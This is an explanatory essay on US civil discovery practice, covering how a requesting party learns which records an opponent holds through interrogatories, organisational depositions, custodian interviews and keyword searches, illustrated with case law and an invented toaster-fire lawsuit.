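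If the company still evades the question, the requesting party can ask the judge to compel an answer, because Rule 37 treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. But the party first has to notice the evasion, which usually means comparing the answer with the question word by word.

Each formal follow-up takes another 30 days and may use up another of the 25 questions. A party that knows the opponent's vocabulary might need one round where a party that doesn't needs three, so the limit is hardest on the party that knows least. It makes sense to keep some questions in reserve. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also advises lawyers to tailor questions to the case instead of using standard sets, which can easily use up the allowance.

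Lawyers often use written questions to ask an opponent to explain its contentions. The U.S. Code (2011) reprints the drafters' explanation that a question is not objectionable simply because it concerns opinion or contention. But a question such as "state every fact and document that supports your defence" is a poor way to discover damaging records because, like initial disclosure, it only requires the opponent to list what helps its own case.

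### Asking in stages

A party that can't yet describe the important documents can first request background papers, such as organisation charts, blank forms, record retention policies and lists of databases, which are usually easy to find. "Sufficient to show" requests work well here. If the consumer asks for documents sufficient to show which departments receive reports of fires and what they record, the manufacturer can choose which papers to produce, but this does little harm if the papers are accurate. The consumer can then use the company's own terms in its second round of requests.

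Lawyers also use the phrase "sufficient to show" with interrogatories. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2016), IBM wanted Kayak, OpenTable and Priceline to add to two of their answers by identifying documents "sufficient to show" how their products carried out certain functions. A party with such an answer knows where to look without receiving every related technical document.

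Judges also favour discovery in stages, though mostly to save money. Shaffer recommends starting with the most important witnesses, the most accessible records and any legal issue that could decide the case with little evidence. He quotes a 2014 decision that called for "an iterative approach" as the claims become clearer.

This staging can work against a party with a knowledge problem. The most important witnesses and most accessible records are often ones an outsider would have guessed. A forgotten database or an unexpected set of notes is more likely to come up later, and the judge may decide that the first stage was enough. The requesting party would do better to propose a first stage for finding out what records exist, and to have a date for the second stage included in the discovery plan.

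Courts have also told parties to seek the information they lack. In *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services* (2008), a federal court in Maryland rejected the idea that a party could justify needlessly broad requests by claiming that it lacked the information to narrow them. That seems reasonable only if the party was free to ask for the information first, and judges have disagreed about how freely parties may do so.

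### Are existence questions still allowed?

Until December 2015, Rule 26(b)(1) expressly allowed discovery of the "existence, description, nature, custody, condition, and location" of documents, and of the identity and location of people who knew about relevant matters. The committee deleted those words, explaining that such discovery was "so deeply entrenched in practice" that the examples cluttered a long rule. It said courts should still permit this discovery when it is relevant and proportional, and noted that a party may need detailed information about its opponent's systems to frame "intelligent requests" for electronic records.

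In *Tucker v. Momentive Performance Materials* (2016), a federal court in West Virginia said that the 2015 amendments had "put an end to 'discovery about discovery'". Shaffer cites this ruling as contrary authority to his own view that information about filing systems remains discoverable. The phrase normally refers to inquiry into how the other side kept, searched for and produced its documents, so the ruling affects existence questions only if judges classify them as discovery about discovery.

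In *IBM v. Zynga*, a Delaware case described by the intellectual property litigation blog IPDE (2023), IBM sought an organisational deposition on the "identity, type, location, and organization" of Zynga's documents about revenue, daily users and similar matters. IBM insisted that it was asking about the substance of the case, not how Zynga collected documents. Judge Williams held that these topics, including the ones on existence and location, were discovery on discovery. IBM therefore had to show that Zynga had withheld or overlooked something significant, but it couldn't.

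The passages IPDE quotes from the ruling do not rely on the deletion. Judge Williams objected that IBM had given no reason why the information mattered to the merits, and noted that Zynga had agreed to produce the documents and had already started. IBM could also name the categories it cared about, so it needed an inventory less than a party that couldn't. Still, IPDE thought parties had usually accepted such topics as valid, and expected the order to be useful in later disputes.

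The reasoning disadvantages a party that knows less than IBM did. If that party must show that something is missing before it can ask what exists, it faces the kind of Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe in disputes over AI.

Courts were refusing such questions well before the deletion. In *Cunningham v. Standard Fire Insurance* (2008), a federal court in Colorado barred a plaintiff's lawyer from questioning an insurer's representative about how the company had organised its documents between 2004 and 2008. The lawyer said he needed the information to frame proper requests, but the court found that the information was irrelevant to the claims for breach of contract and bad faith. Shaffer approves of the ruling and calls discovery for the sake of drafting discovery "unnecessarily expensive".

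That is hard to reconcile with the committee's remark about intelligent requests, which Shaffer himself cites. His point about expense applies more to a deposition, for which the company must prepare a witness, than to one written question about which databases hold complaints. A poorly targeted request can also be expensive, since the company may have to search for documents nobody needs.

Other courts have been more sympathetic. The training organisation ACEDS describes a dispute over a payroll database in which a court ordered testimony about the database, remarking that sometimes "you have to do a little discovery to get discovery". The Delaware Court of Chancery (2023), a state court that mostly hears business disputes, quoted its own rule, which requires proportionality and still contains the older wording on existence and location.

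So the deletion has changed little by itself, and *Tucker* looks like an outlier. The greater risk for a requesting party is that a judge will see its question as an attempt to inspect the other side's search. It can reduce that risk by asking before its opponent has promised or produced anything and by explaining how the answer bears on a claim. The consumer should say that the question is meant to locate reports of earlier fires, which could prove that the manufacturer knew about the defect.

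### What an objection must reveal

Before the 2015 amendments, a responding party could object that a request was too broad, produce some documents anyway, and leave its opponent guessing whether it had withheld others. Rule 34(b)(2)(C) now requires the party to state whether it is withholding anything "on the basis of that objection". If it objects to only part of a request, it must say which part and produce the rest.

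The committee's note allows the responding party to state the limits of its search instead of listing what it is withholding. For example, it could say that it looked only at records from 2021 onwards. The consumer then learns that nobody has looked at 2019 and 2020, and can argue about those years or ask what records cover them.

Rule 26(b)(5) requires a party that withholds privileged documents, such as confidential letters between a company and its lawyers, to describe them well enough for others to assess the claim of privilege. The requesting party therefore at least learns that they exist. An amendment to Rule 26 added the timing and method of this description to the subjects for the planning conference. *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2025) lists Rule 26 among the rules that changed on that date.

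The duty in Rule 34 applies only to material that the request covers. If the manufacturer reads "complaints" to mean letters from customers and produces all of those, it has no objection to explain and no withheld material to disclose, even if its engineers keep a separate file on fires. Similarly, if Walgreen had been asked only for disciplinary documents, it could have truthfully stated that it was withholding nothing, even if it held emails from an inquiry into the leak.

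## How does testimony show which records exist?

A company has 30 days to answer an interrogatory, and its lawyers usually help word the answer. A witness at a deposition has to answer immediately, and the questioner can follow up on any unfamiliar name. If an engineer says she "checked the tracker" before approving the toaster, the questioner can ask what the tracker is, who updates it and how far back it goes.

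The witness's lawyer can do little to stop questions about which records exist. Under Rule 30, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has set, or to ask the court to end an abusive examination. A lawyer who thinks a question about file names is irrelevant can object, but the witness still has to answer.

### Questioning one witness

"Do you have any relevant documents?" is a poor question, because the witness has to decide what is relevant and may have forgotten most of it. People find it easier to describe how they work, and most office work leaves records behind. The passed-over employee's lawyer could ask one of the managers:

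- How did you keep track of the candidates while you were deciding?
- Who came to the meeting where you compared them, and did anybody take notes or share a screen?
- What is the name of the file with the ratings in it, and who else can open it?
- How do you reach the other managers when you don't want to send an email?

Suppose the manager says that someone from human resources showed a spreadsheet called "shortlist v3". The lawyer can now request it by name, along with versions 1 and 2, in which her client may have ranked higher. An unhelpful witness can always claim to have forgotten a meeting, but can less easily claim not to know which program they use every day.

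When the witness is a party to the case, the questioner can also attach a request for documents to the deposition notice. The Advisory Committee wrote in its note to the 1970 amendments that this would help when the documents are "few and simple" and closely related to the questions. According to *Preparing for, taking, and defending depositions*, a guide for lawyers, case law suggests that the party still has the usual 30 days to object, so a witness given only two weeks' notice may arrive without the documents.

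According to the same guide, each side may take ten depositions unless the parties agree to or the judge allows more. All the plaintiffs share one allowance, as do all the defendants. A party needs permission to question the same person twice. Each deposition may last at most one day of seven hours.

The limit of ten depositions is low for a party that doesn't know which employees keep the records. In 1970 the committee stopped requiring a typed transcript of every deposition because there were many "from which nothing useful is discovered". Rule 30 lets a party that doesn't know a person's name describe the person instead, for example as whoever maintains the returns database, but the party must already know that the database exists.

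### Why a company can be a witness

Before 1970, a party that wanted a company's testimony had to pick an officer or managing agent and hope that the person knew the answer. The committee wanted to curb what it called "bandying", in which a party deposes officers in turn and "each disclaims knowledge of facts that are clearly known to persons in the organization".

This can happen even when every witness tells the truth. The toaster company's head of sales might say that engineering deals with safety tests. The head of engineering might say that the quality department does, and the head of quality, who joined last year, might say that her predecessor handled them. The consumer would have used three of her ten depositions and still be unable to name a single record.

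The committee's remedy was the organisational deposition, in which the party lists the matters it wants to ask about and the organisation chooses the witnesses. Some courts had thought it unfair to make a company choose its own witness. The committee replied that this burden was much like that of answering interrogatories, and in any case lighter than the burden on a questioner "ignorant of who in the corporation has knowledge". It also expected companies to benefit, because a party that can't tell who knows the facts may depose far more officers than it needs to. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) adopted the amendments that March, with Justices Black and Douglas dissenting.

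The organisational deposition solves part of the knowledge problem. The requesting party no longer has to find the right person inside the company, although it still has to know what to ask about.

### Choosing and preparing the designees

Designees speak for an organisation. They may be officers, directors, managing agents or anyone else who agrees to do it, and they must testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization". An employee whose interests conflict with the company's, such as one who is suing over an injury, can refuse to serve.

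A designee doesn't need first-hand knowledge, but the organisation must then supply the knowledge. In *K.S. v. City of New York* (2025), a foster care case, Cave summarised the rulings on this duty as requiring an organisation to prepare its designees from documents, past employees and other sources, as far as these are reasonably available. The toaster company's new head of quality therefore can't just answer that something happened before she joined. Someone has to look in the files and probably telephone her predecessor.

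An organisation may say that it doesn't know the answer, but only after making an effort to find out. In *McEvoy v. Washington County* (2025), an employment case, Armistead added that the designee must be able to testify about what the organisation did to prepare. If the head of quality says that she prepared by reading the 2021 test binder and speaking to a technician, the consumer learns that the binder exists and that the technician is a possible witness.

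The questioner can also ask about matters outside the listed topics. But the New York State Bar Association's *Report on Rule 30(b)(6)* (2004) explains that the designee then answers only from personal knowledge, and that the organisation has no duty to prepare anyone for those questions.

An organisation may send several designees. They count together as one of the ten depositions, but the questioner may have seven hours with each, as the Louisiana Law Blog's *Deposing Corporate Representatives?* notes. The New York State Bar Association thought this gave companies a bad incentive, because a company that sends three well-informed witnesses faces twenty-one hours of questions instead of the seven it would face if it sent one barely adequate witness. The association suggested a single seven-hour limit however many people testify, with more time if a fair examination requires it. A party trying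 to find out what records exist would probably prefer the present arrangement, because the people who run different systems can each describe their own.

### When the designee doesn't know

Two rulings from early 2025 give an idea of what happens when the testimony falls short.

The first case is *Fleeman v. County of Kern*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Justin Fleeman was chief deputy in the county sheriff's department. He ran for sheriff in 2018, lost, and then lost his job, which he says was retaliation for his politics. His deposition notice to the county listed 22 topics and subtopics. About ten minutes before the deposition, the county told his lawyer that it would not provide a witness on roughly 12 of them.

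The county had known about the topics for about four months and had never asked the court to limit them. Its main reason for refusing was attorney-client privilege, though its lawyer conceded at the hearing that a witness has to claim privilege question by question. The refused topics included the facts behind the county's defences. The county had pleaded that it dismissed Fleeman partly because of a "thorough and impartial investigation" into misconduct. Such an investigation would normally produce interview notes, emails and a report, so the county had refused testimony on one of the subjects most likely to reveal records.

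The magistrate judge called the county's arguments on its defences frivolous and ordered it to provide prepared witnesses on every topic within days. He also treated sending an unprepared witness as a failure to appear, which Rule 37(d) allows a court to punish. He imposed no penalty but warned the county that it could face one.

Even the unsatisfactory first session led to documents. Fleeman said that the county's witness had relied on papers that Fleeman had never received. The judge ordered the county to hand over any discoverable documents the witness had testified about, at least 24 hours before the next session. Because the witness had already described the documents, Fleeman didn't have to describe them in a request for production.

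The plaintiffs in *K.S.* did worse. They had listed 29 deposition topics, some with as many as 18 subtopics, for a group of foster care agencies. The agencies' five designees testified for nearly seven days and filled more than 1,000 pages of transcript. The plaintiffs wanted to reopen the depositions, partly because the witnesses couldn't answer questions about one child's care before 2015. Cave refused. Two of the agencies had affiliated in 2014, and the only current employee who had worked for one of them before then had not been on the child's care team. Cave concluded that the agencies didn't have the information and couldn't reasonably get it, so they had no further duty.

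For the remaining topics, Cave applied a fairly forgiving test, under which a court would step in only if the answers were egregiously inadequate. She found them, at worst, "lacking in desired specificity in discrete areas." The case differs from *Fleeman* because the county there had refused outright, while the agencies had made an effort. But an outsider can't easily tell a designee who has searched and found nothing from one who has made a modest effort and stopped. Cave acknowledged that the witnesses might have done more to prepare.

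The testimony in *K.S.* also shows why it can help to question several people. One designee was unaware of any paper files from after the affiliation. Another described how staff kept paper records in that period, and a third mentioned documents saved on her own hard drive. A party that had heard only the first would have had little reason to request the records the other two described.

### Topics need describing too

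A list of topics must describe each one with "reasonable particularity", the same phrase that Rule 34 uses for documents. Courts often ask for more here because the organisation has to prepare somebody on each topic. Armistead quoted a standard that calls for "painstaking specificity". A party that wants to learn what records exist must therefore first describe their subject fairly precisely.

Courts have struck out notices for trying to get around this by adding "including but not limited to" before the list. In *Reed v. Bennett* (2000), a federal court in Kansas reasoned that a company can't choose or prepare a witness if it doesn't know the limits of the questioning. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, cites the ruling with approval in its 2017 comment *Advantageous to Both Sides*.

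A party can also list every topic it can think of in its deposition notice. Lawyers for Civil Justice collected cases with notices of 80, 93, 110 and 220 topics, said that more than 50 was commonplace, and wanted a presumptive limit of ten. M. Nieves Bolaños, who represents employees, told the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019) that hundred-topic notices were anomalous in her experience, and that a firm like hers couldn't afford the disputes they would cause. Both sides relied on cases they remembered, and neither offered a count of ordinary notices.

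Like the cap on document requests in the Tiara Yachts case, a limit on topics would encourage broader wording. Bolaños warned that broader wording would make it harder for witnesses to prepare. The drafting committee accepted a similar argument and set no limit.

In *McEvoy*, the judge went through Kristen McEvoy's notice topic by topic. McEvoy, a former prosecutor in Washington County, Oregon, says the district attorney's office penalised mothers for taking leave and dismissed her on her first day back. By the time of the dispute, she had served 53 requests for documents and revised the notice several times.

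Judge Armistead made the plaintiff revise her topics again. Some ran from July 2018, when the current district attorney took office. For those on the office's customs and policies, the judge allowed about five years because the plaintiff had to prove a widespread practice. Other courts have allowed roughly the same period for claims about official customs. Three topics on how the office treated comparable employees had to start in August 2022, when the plaintiff was hired.

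The judge also struck two subtopics as too vague, one on "attitudes and practices toward pregnant employees" and the other on statements or communications about family leave being a "vacation". The order's closing list gives a different letter for the second subtopic, probably by mistake. No designee could find out every comment that anyone in the office had made. McEvoy may well have had good reason to ask about the "vacation" remarks, but she would do better to ask her supervisors one at a time or request messages that contain the word.

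The rest of the ruling largely favored McEvoy. The county had argued that it shouldn't have to prepare a designee to testify about her dismissal because her supervisors were going to testify anyway. Armistead disagreed, partly because McEvoy had been away for the six months before the dismissal and couldn't know everyone who had played a role in it. The judge suggested that the county could designate the supervisors themselves and prepare them to speak for the office as well.

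Another drawback of a list of topics, the law firm Parsons Behle notes, is that the questioner has to be specific without giving away too much strategy. An engineer who testifies as an individual witness gets no list, so the consumer can ask about a nickname or a missing binder without warning. But the engineer also has no duty to look anything up.

### Talking about the topics first

Since December 2020, a party that wants to depose an organisation has had to confer with it in good faith about the topics, before or promptly after serving notice. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Proposed Amendments to Rule 30*, which copied the federal change into that court's own rules, reprints the Advisory Committee's reasons. The committee had heard complaints about long or ambiguous lists of topics and badly prepared witnesses, and it thought that "candid exchanges" about the purpose of the deposition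 and the organisation's "information structure" could help with both.

The requesting party can use the phrase "information structure" to ask where the company keeps its records. For example, the consumer's lawyer can send a draft topic on "heat testing of the toaster" and ask which department stores the results, and in what system. If the company's lawyer says that the quality department uses one database and engineering another, the consumer's lawyer can write two precise topics instead of one vague one. The committee expected the lawyers to talk more than once, and recommended sending a draft list of topics before formal service.

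The duty doesn't require the parties to agree or to discuss who will testify. An earlier draft did require them to discuss the witnesses, and it met strong opposition among some 1,780 written comments and the testimony of 80 witnesses. Bates (2019), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, wrote that organisations have a well-established right to choose their own witnesses, so it was hard to see how they could be obliged to negotiate about the choice. The committee also dropped a duty to discuss the number of topics.

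In *K.S.*, the judge had already narrowed the topics for two other defendants, but nobody asked her to do the same for the foster care agencies. She told the parties that they should have come to her before the depositions. The plaintiffs' long list of topics gave the agencies a good excuse for thin answers, though it may have seemed a safe choice at first.

### From an interrogatory to the failure reports

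An invented example shows how the tools can work together. In her first request, a consumer whose toaster caught fire asks for all documents since 2018 about fire, smoke or overheating in the Model 40 toaster. The company searches for the model number together with those three words and produces 600 pages, mostly customer letters and a spreadsheet of returns. None of the pages describe how the toaster behaved before it went on sale.

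The consumer finds it odd that nobody seems to have tested the toaster. She uses one of her interrogatories to ask the company to identify everyone, inside or outside the company, who tested the toaster or any prototype for heat or electrical safety. Thirty days later, the company names an outside laboratory she has never heard of, Dunmore Testing, but doesn't say where the results are.

She drafts a notice for an organisational deposition instead of requesting "all documents from Dunmore", because the laboratory might test hundreds of products for the company. The notice includes a topic on how the company has received, stored and searched Dunmore's results since 2018. When the lawyers confer, the company's lawyer says that the results are in a database and that the head of quality will testify.

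The head of quality explains that Dunmore uploads each result to a system called QTrack. A record has a project name, a date and a pass or fail mark, and every failure has a separate report attached. The consumer's lawyer asks to see the records for the Model 40. The witness says there aren't any, because a product gets its model number only shortly before launch, and QTrack uses the project name from the design stage. She doesn't know the project name for this toaster. The name wasn't among the topics, so the company had no duty to prepare her for the question. But she knows that an engineer called Ruiz used to open the laboratory's results.

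Ruiz testifies as an individual witness. The lawyer starts by asking what the team called the toaster before it had a number, rather than asking about documents. Ruiz says they called it "Magpie," after the sound it made. The lawyer then asks whether the team met regularly, and Ruiz mentions a Thursday call with notes in a shared folder.

In the next request, the consumer asks for all failure reports in QTrack under the project name Magpie, from January 2018 until the toaster went on sale, and for the notes of the Thursday calls. The company can find these in minutes, and it produces fourteen failure reports. In three of them, the laboratory used the term "thermal event" for a fire that started when the heating element ignited crumbs in the tray.

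The first request arguably covered those reports, since they concerned overheating in that toaster. It failed because the company searched for words that the reports didn't contain. The later request used the company's own vocabulary and specified which system to search, leaving little room for misunderstanding or an objection about burden.

This took the consumer one interrogatory, two depositions and several months. She could have saved a step by adding a deposition topic on every name the company had used for the toaster during its development. That topic would be worth including in most product cases, since outsiders rarely know the internal name and the company can easily look it up.

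The sequence could also have failed. If the company had left Dunmore out of its sworn answer, the consumer would have had to rely on a witness to mention it. She also had to suspect that somebody had tested the toaster. Most people would think of that, but her questions might not have covered a less familiar kind of record, such as a memo from the company's insurer about the toaster's price.

### Do the answers bind the organisation?

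Lawyers often value organisational testimony because it commits the organisation to an answer. Armistead wrote that a fact witness's deposition binds only that witness, while a designee's binds the whole organisation. Courts have disagreed about what "binds" means.

In *United States v. Taylor* (1996), a federal court in North Carolina took the strictest view, holding that a company that left something out of its testimony could not offer further evidence on the point at trial without extremely good cause. A federal court in Washington likewise wrote in 2003 that such testimony is "a sworn corporate admission that is binding on the corporation". But an appeals court had already said in 1982 that it was a misconception to treat the testimony as conclusive, and a New York court held in 1993 that it didn't limit a company's evidence at trial. The New York State Bar Association, which collected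 these rulings, found very few reported cases on the question. In 2017 Lawyers for Civil Justice was still complaining that the question was unsettled. Armistead did not need to settle whether the county could later contradict its designee.

A rule that binds a company to its designee's testimony is of limited help to someone looking for records. Even the strict view only stops the company from using evidence that its designee left out, so it has the same weakness as the penalty for incomplete initial disclosures. If the designee wrongly swears that the toaster company kept no log of fires, the binding denial doesn't give the consumer the log she needs.

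### Documents first or testimony first?

In the 1940s, some defendants asked judges to make their opponents take depositions before requesting documents, but the judges mostly refused. A party can now choose either order, and there are good arguments for each.

Lawyers who represent plaintiffs tend to favour early organisational testimony. Jennie Lee Anderson, who acts for consumers and employees, told the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules that her firm knows "very little" about the structure of the companies it sues when a case begins. She called the organisational deposition "a crash course in the inner workings of the company". In one international price-fixing case, her firm's notice had five headings, such as sales and pricing, each with two to ten specific topics. Another plaintiffs' lawyer, A. J. de Bartolomeo, wrote that these depositions make written discovery more efficient and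 identify other witnesses. The New York State Bar Association, whose members act for both sides, also found them especially useful early in a case for locating information.

A party that waits may also lose the chance to ask. In a 1992 case in New York, the opponent had already produced all its nonprivileged documents, and the judge refused to make it prepare a witness to identify the relevant ones. "No Rosetta stone is necessary to unlock their mysteries," he wrote. IADC's *Advanced Topics in Oral Civil Discovery* cites *Banks v. Office of the Senate Sergeant-at-Arms* (2004), in which a federal court in Washington told the parties to choose topics that would bring out information they hadn't already discovered. In Armistead, however, the judge let McEvoy ask for staff numbers by gender even though the county could have supplied them in writing, because a witness, unlike a document, can explain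 a figure.

The argument for getting documents before questioning witnesses is that a party normally gets only one day with each witness. A lawyer who questions Ruiz before seeing any emails can't show him the one he wrote about a fire, and he can truthfully say that he doesn't remember it. If the email arrives a month later, the lawyer needs the judge's permission to question him again. Documents also show which of a company's hundreds of employees are worth deposing, since the party gets only ten depositions. The New York State Bar Association noted that an organisational deposition can be valuable late in a case, when individual witnesses have failed to explain a document or decision and the company has to explain it instead.

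A requesting party needs early testimony to learn about systems, departments and internal names, which a company can describe without being shown any documents. It needs documents before it asks individuals what they did and why. A sensible order would therefore be a short organisational deposition about records and staff, then targeted document requests, and only then depositions of the main individual witnesses.

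The short early deposition may use up the party's only chance to depose the organisation. Lawyers still disagree about whether a party needs permission to depose an organisation twice. In *UWorld LLC v. USMLE Galaxy LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, UWorld argued that it didn't need permission. Asking for two sessions in the discovery plan is safer, since the Advisory Committee suggested raising organisational depositions at the planning conference. The New York State Bar Association proposed letting a party save unused time for a later session.

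An early deposition that is only about records may also face the objection that defeated IBM in its case against Zynga. A topic limited to one subject, like the consumer's topic on Dunmore's test results, is less vulnerable to that objection.

Rule 31 offers a cheaper method that gets little attention. It lets a party depose an organisation through written questions, which an officer reads out to the designee. The organisation still has to choose and prepare someone, and the session counts as one of the ten depositions, but the questions don't count against the 25 interrogatories. Bates reported that the committee had heard repeated complaints about oral depositions of organisations but of no problems with written ones. The written version would suit a party that wants to know the names of databases and who runs them. However, the organisation sees every question in advance, and nobody can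 follow up on the spot if the designee mentions an unfamiliar name such as "Magpie".

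## How do custodian interviews and searches decide what is found?

The toaster company's first search failed because its lawyers didn't know that the engineers had called the product "Magpie". They could have found out by talking to Ruiz before they searched. Ruiz is a custodian, a person whose files and messages may hold relevant documents. The responding party's lawyers normally interview custodians early in a case. The requesting party doesn't attend these interviews and sees only the resulting list of whose files the other side will search, perhaps a list of search terms, and eventually the documents.

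### Interviewing Ruiz

The lawyer would start with Ruiz's job, because that determines which years and projects matter. If he took over the files of an engineer who left, the lawyer needs those files too.

She would then ask about devices and messaging. Ruiz has a company laptop, but he photographed the burnt toasters with his own phone. He says the team used the company's chat program, except on visits to Dunmore, when they used a WhatsApp group. She has to check straight away whether either app deletes old messages.

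Ruiz drags important emails into a laptop folder called "crumbs" and empties his inbox every January, so a technician who copied only his mailbox would get almost nothing from earlier years. The lawyer also asks what people called the product and its faults, and learns that they said "Magpie" and "thermal event". Finally, she asks whom else she should talk to. Ruiz names an assistant nobody had mentioned, who wrote up the Thursday calls.

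The consumer can't see any of this. If the lawyer forgets to ask about phones, the company's production looks the same as it would if Ruiz had never taken a photograph.

### The duty to ask

The best-known account of the lawyers' duty comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2004) wrote five opinions on discovery. In the fifth, the judge considered why emails that Laura Zubulake requested in June 2002 took some 22 months to reach her.

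UBS's lawyers had repeatedly told employees to keep their documents, but nobody asked one employee, Kim, to hand over her files. Another, Tong, kept an "archive" on Zubulake, and the lawyers apparently never learned that this meant a separate file on her computer. Zubulake's lawyer discovered both employees' emails by asking about them at depositions, and UBS produced them only after thirteen depositions and four repeat sessions. One email appeared to show that a human resources manager knew of Zubulake's discrimination complaint when he discussed her dismissal, though he had testified that he didn't.

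The judge held that lawyers must learn how their client stores and deletes data, which means talking to the technical staff and to the "key players" in the dispute. A lawyer couldn't learn from a company policy that some UBS employees had made special computer files about Zubulake, while others had printed their emails and kept only the paper. Where a company has too many people to interview, the judge suggested running a broad keyword search and preserving every document that matches, without reading them yet.

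She asked only for reasonable steps, and accepted that a source can turn up late despite the lawyers' efforts. The opinion dealt largely with deleted emails, and it doesn't bind other courts. Even so, a New York federal court still quoted its passage on learning a client's systems in *Allianz Risk Transfer v. High Lonesome Wind Power* in September 2026.

### What stays confidential

A requesting party generally can't get the lawyer's notes of these interviews, because the notes have much the same protection as the survivors' statements in Hickman's case. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court also held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice.

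The privilege protects Ruiz's conversation with the company's lawyer but not the facts they discussed, so the consumer's lawyer can still ask him at a deposition where he keeps his emails.

Ford tried to extend the protection further in *Burd v. Ford Motor Co.* (2015), a federal case in West Virginia, by arguing that even the identities of its custodians and its search methods were its lawyers' protected work. The court disagreed, according to the law firm K&L Gates's *For Reliance on Employees' Self-Selection and Failure to Cooperate*.

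Ford let its employees pick out their own documents. It told them what the case was about and suggested search terms, though some employees chose their own terms. The plaintiffs became suspicious when Ford produced so little email. Several employees then gave troubling answers about how they had searched. Ford had also listed certain custodians as having nothing relevant, but relevant material attributable to them turned up in colleagues' files.

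Any requesting party can make that last comparison, as long as someone else kept a copy of the missing document. If Ruiz emailed the head of quality about a fire, and the company produces the message from her mailbox but not from his, either he deleted it or the search of his files was poor.

Ford later refused to share a report on which search terms had worked best and worst. The court ordered Ford to provide an organisational witness to answer questions about its record keeping and search, because the plaintiffs had given specific grounds for doubt. Judges usually require such grounds before they allow these questions. The K&L Gates account does not show that employees hid documents on purpose. Self-selection is a weak method even with honest employees, because each one looks where he remembers putting things and decides for himself what is relevant.

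### Who chooses the custodians?

The responding party normally decides whose records to search and how. Courts often justify this with Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, the Sedona Conference's guidelines on electronic discovery. Under this principle, responding parties are "best situated to evaluate the procedures, methodologies, and technologies" for producing their own electronic records, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer in *Use of Technology Assisted Review Finds Support in Northern District of Illinois*. A requesting party that wants more people's records searched usually has to show what they would add.

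Francis (2013), in *Fort Worth Employees' Retirement Fund v. JP Morgan Chase & Co*, gave a much-cited version of that test. Investors had sued J.P. Morgan over securities backed by home loans. The bank was searching the files of 42 people. The investors asked it to add 30 more, and it agreed to add one.

Francis, a magistrate judge, added 18 of the remaining 29 people as custodians because they were on the working group lists for the deals in dispute, or the bank didn't deny that they were. The bank had used the same lists to choose custodians. He also added Alison Malkin, after the investors cited testimony that she was responsible for looking for potential fraud in the loans, and refused the other ten.

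Three of the ten were deal managers. The bank was already searching the files of the head of their group and another manager in it, so Francis required the investors to show that the three would provide "unique relevant information not already obtained". The investors hadn't suggested what that information might be.

One of the three was Alayne Fleischmann. In 2014 *Rolling Stone* reported that she had sent a managing director, William Buell, a long letter warning about bad loans that the bank was reselling. So the test can exclude someone who has important information that the requesting party doesn't yet know about. But Buell was already one of the 42 custodians, so a search of his files could have found the letter if he kept it and it concerned these deals.

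Francis said that some of the rejected people could be added later if documents linked them to the alleged wrongdoing, and warned the bank that complaints about the cost of new searches would then "fall on deaf ears".

Recent rulings have mostly followed this approach. In a 2024 suit against the Associated Press, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to add the chief executive to a list of 21 custodians (*Order on Plaintiffs' Second Oral Motion to Compel*). Her name appeared 21 times in the agency's log of privileged documents, but the emails that the plaintiffs relied on were mostly from staff briefing her on a crisis, and the court expected those emails to be in the staff's own files. In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas added one of three in-house lawyers whom the defendants had proposed (*Edgar v. Teva Pharmaceuticals Industries*).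 eDiscovery Today's *Request for Four Document Custodians* (2026) reports that a court granted all four custodians that one group of plaintiffs wanted.

A requesting party does better when it asks for a few custodians and gives a reason for each. In *Intel v. Lam*, the plaintiff cut its request from about 50 people to three, argued for each individually, and got all three. Timing also matters. JD Supra's *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues* describes a case in which the plaintiffs asked for six more custodians 18 days before discovery closed, and the judge refused.

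A company can be required to collect documents from employees who aren't on the agreed custodian list. In *Wilson Aerospace v. Boeing*, Boeing admitted that it hadn't searched the documents of an employee, Patrick Murphy, because he wasn't on the list. In July 2026 the judge held that a party can't use a custodian list to avoid collecting "obviously relevant documents", according to eDiscovery Today's *Obviously Relevant Documents Must Be Collected for Non-Disclosed Custodians* (2026). Wilson had asked to add ten custodians to the existing twenty. The judge named three, including Murphy, and told the parties to agree on two more. To use the ruling, a requesting party must first learn that an employee like Murphy exists.

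### Is the responding party really best placed?

Principle 6 has a sound basis, because the toaster company knows that test results are in QTrack and the consumer doesn't. If she could choose its methods, both sides would spend money arguing about software instead of the toasters. The Sedona Conference also asks only for a reasonable process, "not required to be perfect", in its *Commentary on Defense of Process*.

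The company best placed to find a damaging document may also have a strong reason not to find it. Rule 26(g) and the threat of penalties are meant to counter that incentive, but they work only if somebody notices that a document is missing. UBS was far better placed than Zubulake to find Tong's emails, but Zubulake's lawyer was the one who found them.

Another objection is that the burden of proof recreates the Catch-22 seen in disputes over AI. Deposition testimony can help, as it did with Malkin. But most requesting parties can't afford to depose every possible custodian, whereas the responding party can check for overlap in an afternoon.

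When the parties dispute whether a custodian has unique documents, I think courts should ask the company to check. A judge could order it to run the agreed search on one disputed mailbox and report how many relevant documents no other custodian had. That would cost far less than adding ten people, and the court would have a count instead of a guess. Requiring this check for every name on a list of 50 would be unfair, so the requesting party would still have to narrow its request.

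In *Family Wireless #1, LLC v. Auto. Techs., Inc* (2016), a federal court in Connecticut added custodians and remarked that producing many documents doesn't show that there are no others to find.

### Keywords and hit reports

Once a company has collected its custodians' files, it has to pick out the relevant ones, usually by searching for a list of keywords. The parties often negotiate the list with the help of a hit report, which gives the number of documents that contain each term and sometimes the number that contain that term and no other on the list. If "heat" appears in 200,000 documents, the parties might limit it to documents that also mention the toaster. If "combustion event" appears in none, the consumer has probably guessed the wrong jargon.

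A hit report covers only the words on the list, though, so it can't reveal that "Magpie" is missing.

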